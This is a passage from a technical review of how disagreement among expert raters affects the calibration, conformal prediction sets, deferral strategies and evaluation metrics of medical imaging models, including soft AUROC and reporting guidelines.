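A developer with only majority labels would see a clear improvement from each correction, even though the network was getting worse at predicting what a rater would say. The middle cluster can explain the size of the error. A network that is certain about that cluster overstates agreement there by 30 percentage points, so if a third of the data points are in it, the average error is about 10 percentage points.

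To see why this happens, take a yes-or-no diagnosis with logit $z$ and prediction $p = 1/(1+e^{-z/T})$. If the label is $q$, the cross-entropy loss changes with $T$ as follows:

$$\frac{dL}{dT} = -\frac{z}{T^2}\,(p-q).$$

Suppose 70% of physicians would call an X-ray positive and the network's logit is 2, which gives a prediction of 0.88 when $T = 1$. With the soft label 0.7, the derivative of the loss with respect to $T$ is −0.36, so raising $T$ lowers the loss until $T$ reaches about 2.4, where the prediction is 0.7. With the majority label of 1, the derivative is +0.24, and lowering $T$ lowers the loss however low $T$ already is. With majority labels, only the X-rays on which the network disagrees with the majority push $T$ up, so its final value depends on how often the network disagrees, not on how close the vote was.

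The toy experiment makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Its best $T$ for majority labels was 0.62, so the network had started out underconfident about them. Tao and colleagues also tested eight combinations of dataset and network, and the network started out overconfident in all eight. Temperature scaling with majority labels brought every one closer to the rater distribution, but not close enough. The remaining error was larger for cases on which raters were more divided. For one network on the CIFAR-10H photographs, majority labels gave a $T$ of 2.03 and soft labels gave 3.18. In practice, a network calibrated to majority labels is likely to remain overconfident, but the calibration only sometimes makes the overconfidence worse.

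### Remedies that use individual ratings

The simplest remedy is to keep temperature scaling and choose $T$ using vote shares. Tao and colleagues also tried choosing it from one randomly drawn rating per case. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It recalculates each logit as a weighted combination of all the logits, so it can learn which diagnoses raters tend to confuse. When only majority labels are available, Tao and colleagues smooth them by an amount based on the network's average uncertainty.

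The table gives the calibration error against the rater distribution for one network on each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10H photographs | ChaosNLI sentences | ISIC 2019 skin images | DermaMNIST skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.0% | 27.8% | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.3% | 10.6% | 18.7% | 22.3% |
| Temperature, vote shares | 1.5% | 3.2% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
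| Temperature, one rating per case | 1.5% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| Dirichlet, vote shares | 1.3% | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| Temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.6% | 4.2% | 9.3% | 5.1% |

In all eight combinations, Dirichlet calibration with vote shares reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The same method with majority labels did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight, so the gain came from using vote shares rather than from the method's flexibility.

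The result for one rating per case fits the earlier argument about gradients and is the most useful for hospitals, which could have each calibration X-ray read once by a randomly assigned physician. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 cases were enough to bring the error below 2%. Smoothing needs no new ratings but is less dependable. It reduced the error by 77% for one network but by only 9% for another, which it made very underconfident.

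The medical results need a large caveat because the dermatologists were simulated. For each ISIC 2019 image, software generated nine ratings from a table of error rates based on published agreement figures. A melanoma, for example, was rated "melanoma" 73% of the time, however clear or ambiguous the photograph was. Real dermatologists disagree far more about some photographs than others. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest repeating the tests on chest X-ray collections that several radiologists have read.

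The simulation also assumes that every image has one correct class and that all disagreement is error, as a hidden-truth model does. Under these assumptions, a network that recognised every melanoma perfectly would have to lower its confidence to 73% to match the raters. This would improve its score in the table but make its probabilities less accurate about the disease.

Other groups have applied the idea to real ratings. Grand Challenge's *TwinTrack* page describes a program that outlines pancreatic tumours on CT scans, then adjusts its probabilities to match the average expert response. The program is meant for cases where expert disagreement reflects real uncertainty, which is when this target makes most sense.

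### Whether ordinary calibration error still means anything

Some researchers would stop measuring calibration against majority labels altogether. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the usual measure is ill-defined when people disagree, because it assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. They tested the measure on part of ChaosNLI, using an "oracle" that reported the exact split of the 100 human votes on each pair of sentences. The oracle matched the majority label every time, but its average confidence was only 75%, so its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model.

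Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human votes on each item. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their main measure is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the vote share. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect predictions.

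This argument is convincing for sentences, where human judgement is the only standard, but less so for diseases with better evidence. If every patient had a CT scan, calibration error measured against the scans would be meaningful however much the physicians disagreed about the X-rays.

Tao and colleagues keep the ordinary measure but replace the majority label with a randomly drawn rater's answer. This works with few ratings, but a useless model can score well. If physicians call 30% of all X-rays positive, a model that predicts 0.3 for every patient is perfectly calibrated by this measure. The distance proposed by Baan and colleagues would detect such a model, but it requires many votes per case. Suppose that 70% of physicians would call an X-ray positive and a model correctly predicts 0.7. If only three physicians voted, the model would appear to be wrong by 0.21 on average. The Michigan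 training X-rays have two to four ratings each, which is enough for a measure averaged over many cases but too few to judge individual predictions.

### Prediction sets for skin conditions

A model can also express uncertainty by listing several possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction is a method for making such lists with a guarantee that they contain the right label a chosen share of the time, such as 73%. The basic version works like this:

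1. The developer sets aside labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. The developer picks a threshold that about 27% of these probabilities fall below. With 99 cases, it is the 27th lowest.
4. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis whose probability is at or above the threshold.

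The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce long lists. It requires the new patient to come from the same population as the earlier cases, and it applies only to the kind of label the developer used.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, showed how much the kind of label matters. They used photographs of 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible for each case, and the researchers converted these rankings into weights. If a dermatologist ranks eczema first and ties psoriasis and ringworm for second, eczema gets a weight of 0.67 and the other two get 0.17 each. These weights are a convention, since the dermatologists never stated probabilities.

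When the researchers set the threshold using only the top-weighted condition for each case, the lists included that condition about 73% of the time, as intended. But the lists contained only 62% of the dermatologists' total weight, so they often left out conditions that the experts considered plausible. To fix this, the researchers drew ten labels per case at random, in proportion to the weights, and set the threshold using all of them. The lists then contained 73% of the total weight, and their average length grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

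The proven guarantee is weaker than this result. As *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, using several labels from the same patient breaks the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case are interchangeable. Stutz and colleagues could therefore prove coverage of only $1 - 2\alpha$ for a target of $1 - \alpha$, which is 46% for a target of 73%. Drawing one label per case restores the full guarantee but makes the results depend more on the random draw. Another version restores almost all of the guarantee by setting aside further cases.

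For ARDS, the list can contain "ARDS", "no ARDS" or both, and "both" means that the case is uncertain. If 70% of physicians would call an X-ray positive, a list with only "ARDS" would contain the majority label but leave out the answer of the other 30%. To cover more of the physicians' opinions, the method would have to include both labels more often.

Stutz and colleagues say their lists cover the experts' opinions, not the patient's actual condition. They call a guarantee about the condition "an impossible task" because nobody observes it in such data. If dermatologists tend to overlook a disease, the lists will probably omit it too.

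### Whether a model's own uncertainty reveals disagreement

All these remedies need some record of how raters answered. Developers could do without this record if a network's own uncertainty identified the cases that divide experts, but Tao and colleagues found little sign that it does. They tried a version of temperature scaling that used each prediction's uncertainty to choose a separate $T$ for each case, with majority labels as the target, and it did no better than a single $T$.

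Lung nodules show why the probability of disease might differ from the proportion of experts who diagnose it. The LIDC-IDRI collection contains 1,018 chest CT scans, and four radiologists marked the nodules on each. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), most of their disagreement is about whether a nodule is present, rather than where its edge lies. *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) found that, in image patches where at least one radiologist had marked something, on average half of the radiologists had marked nothing. This was after they had seen one another's anonymous markings and had a chance to change their own.

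A blurred edge is visible in the image, so a network can easily learn to predict uncertainty there. Whether a small spot counts as a nodule depends partly on each radiologist's threshold, which the image doesn't show. A network trained on one answer per scan could therefore predict uncertainty along the edge of every nodule without indicating where two of the four radiologists saw no nodule.

Evidence from other kinds of image is mixed. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) used photographs of the retina in which two observers had traced the blood vessels. The observers disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels, nearly all close to a vessel's edge. Two uncertainty scores were fairly good at finding the disputed pixels, with AUROCs of about 0.81. Within the disputed pixels, though, every score was close to chance. This is expected if one observer's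 tracing serves as the correct answer, because the model has no information about which observer the researchers chose.

Other studies found a closer match between a model's uncertainty and expert disagreement. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) describes a model that estimates how many cells in a lung tumour carry PD-L1, a protein that doctors measure to help choose a treatment. Pathologists disagreed more about the slides on which the model was more uncertain, so sending those slides for review left slides on which they disagreed less. In *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026), the model's uncertainty was lowest where experts agreed and highest where they disagreed.

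That second model was built to learn from several experts' markings, which may explain its success. *LEXU* (Abutalip, 2026) reports that a training method focused on regions where experts disagree improved the correlation between uncertainty and disagreement by 55% for whole images and 23% for pixels. Developers who want to use a network's uncertainty to find disputed X-rays should at least check it on some X-rays that several physicians have read.

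### Letting the network defer to a physician

Farzaneh and colleagues made that check for ARDS and asked whether a network should handle the X-rays it classifies with high confidence and pass the rest to a physician. They used 414 X-rays from 115 Michigan patients with severe breathing failure. Nine physicians read between 123 and 414 X-rays each, and every image had at least six readers. The researchers scored each physician against the majority label from the others. They scored the network, an updated version of the one from 2021, against the same nine sets of majority labels and averaged the results.

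The network's prediction counted as uncertain when its probability was between 0.357 and 0.643. Ratings from 3.5 up to 5.5 round to an equivocal 4 or 5, and rescaling those limits to 0–1 gives (3.5 − 1)/7 = 0.357 and (5.5 − 1)/7 = 0.643. The probability fell in this range for 20.8% of the X-rays.

| Strategy | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | X-rays a physician reads |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 0.808 (0.767–0.850) | 100% |
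| Network alone | 0.847 (0.806–0.887) | 0% |
| Physician first, network decides equivocal X-rays | 0.824 (0.781–0.862) | 100% |
| Network first, physician decides uncertain X-rays | 0.869 (0.835–0.903) | 20.8% |
| Average of both ratings | 0.860 (0.822–0.894) | 100% |
| Weighted average, mostly 70% network | 0.871 (0.836–0.905) | 100% |

Letting the network go first was almost as accurate as the best strategy and needed about a fifth of the physicians' reading time. On the X-rays where the network was uncertain, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the network 59.6%. These X-rays made up 20.8% of the total, so using the physicians' answers for them raised overall accuracy by about 2 points, from 0.847 to 0.869.

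The reverse strategy helped less because physicians called so few X-rays equivocal, although the network did better than they did on those (79.4% against 62.6%). The network and the physician were both uncertain about only 1.7% of X-rays. The researchers also tried sending every disagreement between physician and network to a second physician, which gave an accuracy of 0.871 but required 122.9 readings per 100 X-rays.

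The differences in accuracy are modest. The full panel labelled 326 of the 414 X-rays negative, so a program that called every X-ray negative would have scored 0.787 while finding no cases. Sensitivity, which is more informative here, was 0.727 for physicians, 0.789 for the network and 0.796 with deferral. Deferral raised sensitivity very little compared with the network alone, and most of its benefit came from fewer false alarms. It was more accurate than the physician alone for eight of the nine physicians, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

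Farzaneh and colleagues simulated all the strategies by combining readings the physicians had already made. No physician saw the network's output or knew that it would hand over the difficult cases. Physicians who could hand over doubtful X-rays might say they were unsure more often, and those who received only difficult X-rays might read them differently. Access to the rest of each patient's record may also explain why the physicians did better than the network on the uncertain X-rays.

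How many X-rays a network defers depends on its calibration. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses lung nodules and refers doubtful ones to a specialist network. Platt scaling cut the language model's calibration error from 8.5% to 4.2% and raised the share of nodules it decided without referral from 65% to 77%. A correction that softened its predictions would lower that share. If the ARDS network needed as much extra softening as the CIFAR-10H network did, X-rays with predictions between about 0.28 and 0.72 would fall inside the uncertain band.

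The choice of target matters even more. Both studies judged accuracy against other readers, so neither could detect a bias that the readers shared. In the hypothetical hospital, a network calibrated to the physicians would give every patient with faint haze a probability of 0.3. Because this is below 0.357, it would rule out ARDS in all 100 of them, including the 60 who have it, and no physician would review their X-rays. A network calibrated to CT scans would give them 0.6 and defer to physicians, but this would not help most of them because the physicians would still say "no" 70% of the time. These patients need a CT scan rather than a second reading of the same X-ray.

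## How label uncertainty should be reported when a model is evaluated

Developers usually summarise a model's performance in one number, such as an AUROC, whether they want the model to detect the disease or reproduce the experts' labels. That number depends on the model and on who labelled the test cases, how the researchers combined the labels and which cases they left out.

### What a single score hides

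Suppose three physicians rate six X-rays on the eight-point Michigan scale, and a model gives each X-ray a probability of ARDS.

| X-ray | Ratings | Model's probability | Label by majority vote | Label by the 4.5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 7 | 0.95 | Positive | Positive |
| B | 4, 4, 8 | 0.60 | Negative | Positive |
| C | 6, 5, 4 | 0.55 | Positive | Positive |
| D | 2, 1, 3 | 0.45 | Negative | Negative |
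| E | 5, 5, 1 | 0.40 | Positive | Negative |
| F | 1, 2, 1 | 0.05 | Negative | Negative |

With majority labels, the model ranks the positive X-ray above the negative one in six of the nine possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.67. With labels from the 4.5 rule, it ranks all nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.00. The researchers could also reach 1.00 by using only the third physician's ratings, or by leaving out the three X-rays on which the physicians disagreed. A test set of only six X-rays exaggerates the effect, but the same choices also affect results on large test sets.

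The Michigan X-rays are a real example. In their abstract, Gao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.850, which rises to 0.973 when they remove equivocal test cases. Even starting from the 0.873 in the paper's detailed results, the same network went from ranking 12.7% of pairs wrongly to 2.7%.

Gao and colleagues counted an image as "equivocal" if $D$, their measure combining the physicians' doubt with their disagreement, was 2 or more. Of the 1,005 test images, 528 met this cutoff. The median $D$ in the test set was also 2, so a small change in the cutoff could have reclassified many images. For instance, if two physicians both rate an X-ray 6, $D$ is exactly 2, and the image counts as equivocal even though they agree that the patient probably has ARDS. With a cutoff of 2.1, it would have counted as clear.

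A hospital also couldn't expect an AUROC of 0.973 in practice. It would need two to four physicians to rate each X-ray to find out which ones belong to the clear group, and would then have little need for the network. The figure is still useful because it shows that the network's output rarely conflicts with the ratings of physicians who are confident and agree. Readers need both figures to see that most of the network's apparent errors are on images with doubtful labels.

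Excluding doubtful cases raised the scores in other studies as well. In the Emory experiment, the best AUROC rose from about 0.83 to 0.88. The TriVerity test for bacterial infection scored 0.76 on all patients and 0.83 on those with definite diagnoses.

The usual confidence interval shows how much the score might change with a different sample of patients, but it is calculated as if every label were certain. A study with a very large test set could report an AUROC of 0.87 with a margin of error of 0.01, even if labels from another panel of equally qualified physicians would have given 0.83.

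### Scoring a model against probabilities

Researchers can avoid forcing a yes-or-no label on each test case by using a version of the AUROC that accepts soft labels. Let $p_i$ be the soft label of case $i$, and treat it as the probability that the case is positive. For any two cases, $p_j(1-p_i)$ is then the weight on case $j$ being positive and case $i$ negative. The soft AUROC is the share of this weight that belongs to pairs the model ranks in the right order:

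$$\text{soft AUROC} = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ ranked above } i} p_j(1-p_i)}{\sum_{j \neq i} p_j(1-p_i)}.$$

With hard labels, every weight is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the ordinary AUROC. For the six X-rays above, with vote shares as soft labels, it gives 0.78.

Take three X-rays with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a model that ranks them in exactly that order.

| Positive case | Negative case | Weight | Ranked correctly? |
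|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | No |

The correct pairs have a weight of 1.71 out of 1.82, so the soft AUROC is 0.94, the highest any model could reach on these X-rays. It is below 1 because the X-ray labelled 0.6 will sometimes be positive when the one labelled 0.9 is negative, and a model that ranks the 0.9 X-ray higher then gets that pair wrong.

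Lionetti and colleagues recommend soft metrics for medical studies, but their paper gives two expressions for the soft AUROC as if they were equal. For these three X-rays, one gives 0.95 and the other gives 0.76. They differ in how they treat a case paired with itself. An X-ray labelled 0.6 is partly positive and partly negative, so its pair with itself has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both expressions include these self-pairs, which raises the total weight from 1.82 to 2.24. The first expression counts them all as correct (2.13 / 2.24), and the second counts them all as wrong (1.71 / 2.24).

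The paper does not link to any code, so it is unclear which expression produced its results. Fortunately, the choice hardly matters in a large test set. If $n^+$ is the sum of the soft labels and $n^-$ is the number of cases minus that sum, the gap between the two expressions is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{n^+ n^-}.$$

The numerator of this fraction can't exceed $n^+$ or $n^-$, so the gap is at most $2/N$ for $N$ cases, or 0.002 for 1,000 X-rays. In a small test set, it makes more sense to leave out self-pairs, as in the calculation that gave 0.94, because doctors never have to rank an X-ray against itself.

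Since a perfect ranking may not have a soft AUROC of 1, researchers should report the highest score possible on their test set, which they can find by ranking the cases by their soft labels. Suppose three physicians vote on 100 X-rays. Twenty get three votes for ARDS, ten get two, fifteen get one and the rest get none. The highest possible score is then about 0.98. It could be much lower in a dataset where physicians disagree more, and a soft AUROC that looks mediocre might be close to the best possible.

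Lionetti and colleagues also give a soft version of average precision. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and average precision summarises it as the model flags more and more cases. In the soft version, precision among the top $i$ cases is their average soft label, and each case's contribution is in proportion to its own label:

$$\text{soft AP} = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{n^+}\cdot\frac{p_1+\dots+p_i}{i}.$$

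For the three X-rays, the precisions are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.53, and the soft average precision is 0.82. If a majority rule had turned the labels into 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary AUROC and average precision would both have been 1.

Both soft metrics work with soft labels from any source, so their results are hard to interpret unless researchers say where the labels came from. For example, the X-ray rated 6, 5 and 4 had a label of 0.57, 0.67 or 0.74, depending on the method. When the labels are vote shares, a soft AUROC measures how well a model ranks X-rays by how many physicians would call them positive. If the physicians all overlook faint haze, a model that overlooks it too will score well.

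Soft metrics based on ranking also don't measure calibration, which requires a score that uses the probabilities themselves. Tao and colleagues report calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels. A model gets the lowest expected Brier score by predicting the true split of expert opinion.

### How soft metrics change the ranking of models

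Lionetti and colleagues compared four standard image networks on 13 medical tasks to see whether soft metrics would lead researchers to prefer different models. Three tasks came from ENHANCE, a set of skin images in which groups of students had rated each growth's asymmetry, border and colour. The other ten came from two collections of chest X-rays, VinDr and CheXpert. The team kept each network fixed, trained a simple classifier on its output, and scored the classifier against both hard labels and averaged ratings.

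The table shows two tasks in which the leading network changed. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

| Network | VinDr pneumothorax, AUROC | VinDr pneumothorax, soft AUROC | CheXpert cardiomegaly, AUROC | CheXpert cardiomegaly, soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.958 | 0.903 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.678 |
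| VGG-16 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| ViT-base | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.632 | 0.616 |

With soft metrics, EfficientNet fell from first place to third on VinDr pneumothorax. Across the 13 tasks, the top model changed in four with AUROC and in five with average precision. The paper's text suggests somewhat more change than its results show. It lists pulmonary fibrosis and pleural thickening as examples where soft metrics changed the top model, but VGG-16 led on both tasks with either kind of metric.

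The text also attributes its most striking figure to the wrong dataset. Lionetti and colleagues used $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, to measure how closely the two kinds of score match. The text gives an $R^2$ of 0.465 for the AUROC on CheXpert pneumothorax, but the table gives 0.916 for CheXpert and 0.465 for VinDr pneumothorax. Recalculating from the individual scores gives about 0.92 for CheXpert and 0.46 for VinDr, so the table is right. Each value is based on only four networks, so one unusual network can change it a lot.

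Many of the changes in ranking were tiny. On skin colour, for example, VGG-16 moved into first place with a soft AUROC of 0.560 against 0.558. Some tasks had too little data for a useful comparison. On CheXpert pneumothorax, EfficientNet had an ordinary AUROC of 0.145, far worse than guessing, probably because the test set contained only a few positive X-rays.

The researchers also rescored ten models from a public CheXpert leaderboard using soft AUROC. On cardiomegaly, the top model dropped to sixth and the fourth-placed model moved into first. But all ten had ordinary AUROCs between 0.929 and 0.947 and soft AUROCs between 0.822 and 0.836, so a hospital would have little reason to care which came first. On three of the five leaderboard tasks, the same model ranked first by both measures.

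A large drop in average precision can also reflect a change in the baseline. When soft labels replaced hard ones for the border of skin growths, average precision fell from about 0.78 to 0.26. A model that ranks cases at random has an average precision equal to the average label. That average was probably much higher with hard labels, because any case whose ratings averaged above 1 on the original scale became a hard "yes". Most of the fall is likely to come from the lower baseline with soft labels, so it doesn't mean that the hard-label score was too optimistic by 0.5.

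The most useful result is that model rankings were more stable under soft metrics. Lionetti and colleagues redrew the raters' answers at random 1,000 times and measured how similar the resulting rankings were, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The average correlation was 0.50 for AUROC and 0.60 for soft AUROC, and 0.51 for average precision and 0.65 for its soft version. A likely reason is that one changed vote can reverse a majority label but moves a vote share only slightly. The gain was clear for VinDr pulmonary fibrosis on both metrics, but there was no sign of it for CheXpert pneumothorax. Even with soft AUROC, a correlation of 0.60 means that the ranking still depended heavily on whose answers the researchers had.

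Soft metrics seem to make comparisons between models moderately more reliable. There is less evidence that they identify the better model, since no experiment here compared the rankings with patients' confirmed diagnoses.

### Other ways to handle doubtful test labels

The simplest alternative is to score the model against each rater separately. In the example with six X-rays, the AUROC is 0.67 against the first and second physicians and 1.00 against the third. Reporting the average of 0.78 with the range of 0.67 to 1.00 is more informative than reporting any single figure. Some of the range may come from individual raters' inconsistency rather than real disagreement between them. Lionetti and colleagues mention a 2021 method that corrects for this before averaging, but it requires an estimate of how often each rater would change their answer.

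Another option is to score the model and a left-out physician against the majority of the other physicians, as Farzaneh and colleagues did for ARDS. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) argued for this kind of human comparison when the reference standard depends on judgement.

A model's score against a fallible panel is easier to interpret beside a physician's score against the same panel. Suppose 30% of X-rays show ARDS, and physicians make independent errors at the rates used earlier (a sensitivity of 0.727 and a specificity of 0.838). A flawless model would match the majority of three physicians on only about 90% of X-rays, because the majority is sometimes wrong. A fourth physician would match it on about 75%. A model that scores 85% therefore agrees with the panel much more often than a typical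 physician does. This doesn't prove that the model is better at recognising ARDS, because it may share the panel's mistakes.

### Sampling plausible reference labels

When researchers have only a few ratings per case, they can ask how the score would change if the panel had been different. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a method for this and applied it to skin conditions. Each dermatologist had listed several possible diagnoses, so there was uncertainty within each list as well as disagreement between dermatologists. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a simplified version works like this:

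1. For each case, work out how plausible every possible split of expert opinion is, given the ratings.
2. Draw one plausible split for each case and take its most popular answer as the label.
3. Score the model against this set of labels.
4. Repeat many times, then report the average score and its range.

Suppose two of three physicians vote for ARDS, and the researchers considered every split of opinion $q$ equally likely before seeing the votes. The chance that most physicians would in fact say "no" is

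$$\int_0^{0.5} 12\,q^2(1-q)\,dq = 0.31.$$

If all three physicians vote for ARDS, the chance that a sampled label is "not ARDS" is 0.06. In a hypothetical test set, the physicians are unanimous on 160 X-rays and divided on 40. A model matches the majority on 144 of the unanimous X-rays and 28 of the divided ones, so its accuracy against the majority label is 86%. Against sampled labels, its accuracy averages 79.5%, with a 95% range of about 75% to 84% from label uncertainty alone.

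Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The right diagnosis was significantly uncertain for much of their dataset, and they concluded that standard evaluation severely overestimated performance. Measures such as top-k accuracy (how often the reference diagnosis is among the model's first k suggestions) could change by several percentage points.

But a lower score may be no more accurate, because the sampled labels depend only on the physicians' ratings and ignore anything the model has correctly detected in the image. For example, on X-rays with a two-to-one vote, a model that always gives the answer most physicians would give would match the three-physician majority 69% of the time but the sampled labels only 57% of the time, although its true score is 100%.

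The result also depends on how much researchers trust each rater. Treating every split of votes as equally likely is probably too pessimistic for X-rays that all three physicians found clear, and a model of how experts usually vote would be better. Sampling is most helpful for showing that a confidence interval is too narrow, and is less dependable for correcting the score itself.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

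Latent class analysis applies the hidden-truth approach to evaluation. Researchers treat the model's output as one more imperfect reading and estimate the accuracy of the model and each reader from how often they agree.

The calculation is simple if false positives and false negatives are equally common and all readers err independently. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of reader $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the share of cases on which readers $i$ and $j$ agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

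$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

With a model $m$ and two physicians, the physicians' accuracies cancel out:

$$(2a_m-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{m1}-1)(2A_{m2}-1)}{2A_{12}-1}.$$

Suppose the physicians agree with each other on 68% of X-rays, and the model agrees with each of them on 74%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, so the model's estimated accuracy is 90%. The same method gives an estimated accuracy of 80% for each physician. Researchers can therefore find that a model is more accurate than the physicians without knowing the right answer for any X-ray, which they can't do with a panel label or a vote share.

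The independence assumption is hard to defend for a model trained on physicians' labels. A model with a true accuracy of 80% that had learned some of the physicians' mistakes could produce the same agreement figures, and the method would still estimate its accuracy at 90%. Latent class analysis is more convincing when it combines results based on different evidence, such as those from an X-ray model, a radiologist reading CT scans and a blood test.

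| Method | Main assumption | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Soft AUROC and average precision | The soft labels measure what the researchers want to predict | Comparing models when several raters read every case |
| Scoring against each rater | The raters are equally qualified and read similar cases | A small group of raters who all read the whole test set |
| Left-out expert | The expert and the model have comparable information | Testing a claim that a model performs as well as a physician |
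| Sampled reference labels | The assumed range of expert opinion is realistic | Widening the confidence interval when there are few ratings per case |
| Latent class analysis | Readers err independently, or the researchers know how their errors are linked | Combining tests that rely on different evidence |

### What current guidelines require

Several checklists set out what researchers should report about a medical model. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* covers all kinds of prediction models and has 27 main items. Three subitems concern how researchers determined the outcome. Researchers should define the outcome and say how and when they assessed it. If the assessment "requires subjective interpretation", they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. They should also report any steps to blind the assessors.

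None of these three parts mentions the number of assessors, how often they agreed, or how the researchers combined their answers. A study could follow all three without reporting that its physicians had split two to one on a third of the test cases. A separate item covers the flow of participants through the study, so researchers should report excluded patients there, but it doesn't require a second set of results with those patients included.

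Guidelines for medical imaging require more. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, the updated *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani and Klontzas, 2024) replaces the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" and requires researchers to report the raters' qualifications and training. They must also report how much raters disagree with one another and with themselves. Of the 16 guideline publications in the review, 13 had some requirement about the reference standard or the labelling process. Under one of them, RIDGE, researchers should use several experts and explain how they resolved disagreements. The CAR framework recommends either a consensus of several experts or confirmation from patients' outcomes or pathology.

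The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* similarly includes the instructions given to raters, their experience and their agreement scores.

Two newer documents cover related topics. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025), listed in the EQUATOR Network's library of guidelines, builds on the 2015 STARD checklist, which already required researchers to explain how they handled indeterminate results, including those of the reference standard. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for assessing the quality and risk of bias of a prediction model in a finished study, including bias from the way researchers determined the outcome.

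In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration advises developers to report "agreement" and avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity if they compare a new test with something other than an accepted reference standard. An expert panel can still count as a reference standard if it is the best available method, so this advice doesn't settle which terms ARDS researchers should use. In its guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, the agency advises developers to state how many clinicians set the reference standard, what their qualifications were, what information they had and how the developers dealt with inconsistent readings.

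Under these provisions, readers would learn a good deal about where the labels came from. The main gap is that the reported score need not reflect the labels' uncertainty. A study of the Michigan X-rays could report its average kappa of 0.366, as CLAIM requires, and still give an AUROC with a confidence interval calculated as if every label were certain. None of the provisions described here requires results with and without equivocal cases, a soft metric or the individual ratings for each case.

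Researchers don't always follow the existing rules either. The *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* checked 186 studies of neural networks for cancer imaging against the original version of CLAIM. Only 25% defined the reference standard or used a standard set of definitions, and 3% explained why they had chosen that reference standard. Half of the studies used a strong standard, such as tissue samples or follow-up, so poor reporting doesn't always mean poor labels. These figures predate the 2024 update to CLAIM, and reporting may have improved since, but a longer checklist will achieve little if journals don't enforce it.

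### The case for a fixed adjudicated standard

Some researchers and regulators prefer to give each test case a single label before running the model, and to report one main result. This makes models easier to compare, because they are all tested against the same labels. It also gives doctors familiar measures such as sensitivity, which they can use to estimate how many patients a model would miss. A soft AUROC of 0.69 with a ceiling of 0.91 is much harder for them to use.

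A fixed standard, with one adjudicated label per case and an analysis plan written in advance, also limits researchers' freedom to choose a flattering result. Researchers can calculate a soft label for the same X-ray in at least three ways, and the sampling method requires an assumption about how experts usually vote. A developer could therefore try every combination and publish the best result.

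These are good reasons to have an adjudicated label, but they don't justify reporting only that label. Researchers can lock the individual ratings before the test as easily as the panel's final answers, and they can specify the formula for a soft metric in the same plan. Adjudication also involves choices that can affect the result. For the six X-rays in the earlier example, the majority vote gave an AUROC of 0.67, while the 4.5 rule gave 1.00.

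A fixed label also doesn't show whether another panel would have reached the same answer. If two models differ by 0.01 in AUROC, a second panel's labels might well reverse their order, and nobody can check this from the adjudicated labels alone. The most sensible approach is probably to keep the adjudicated result as the main one and publish an analysis of the individual ratings beside it.

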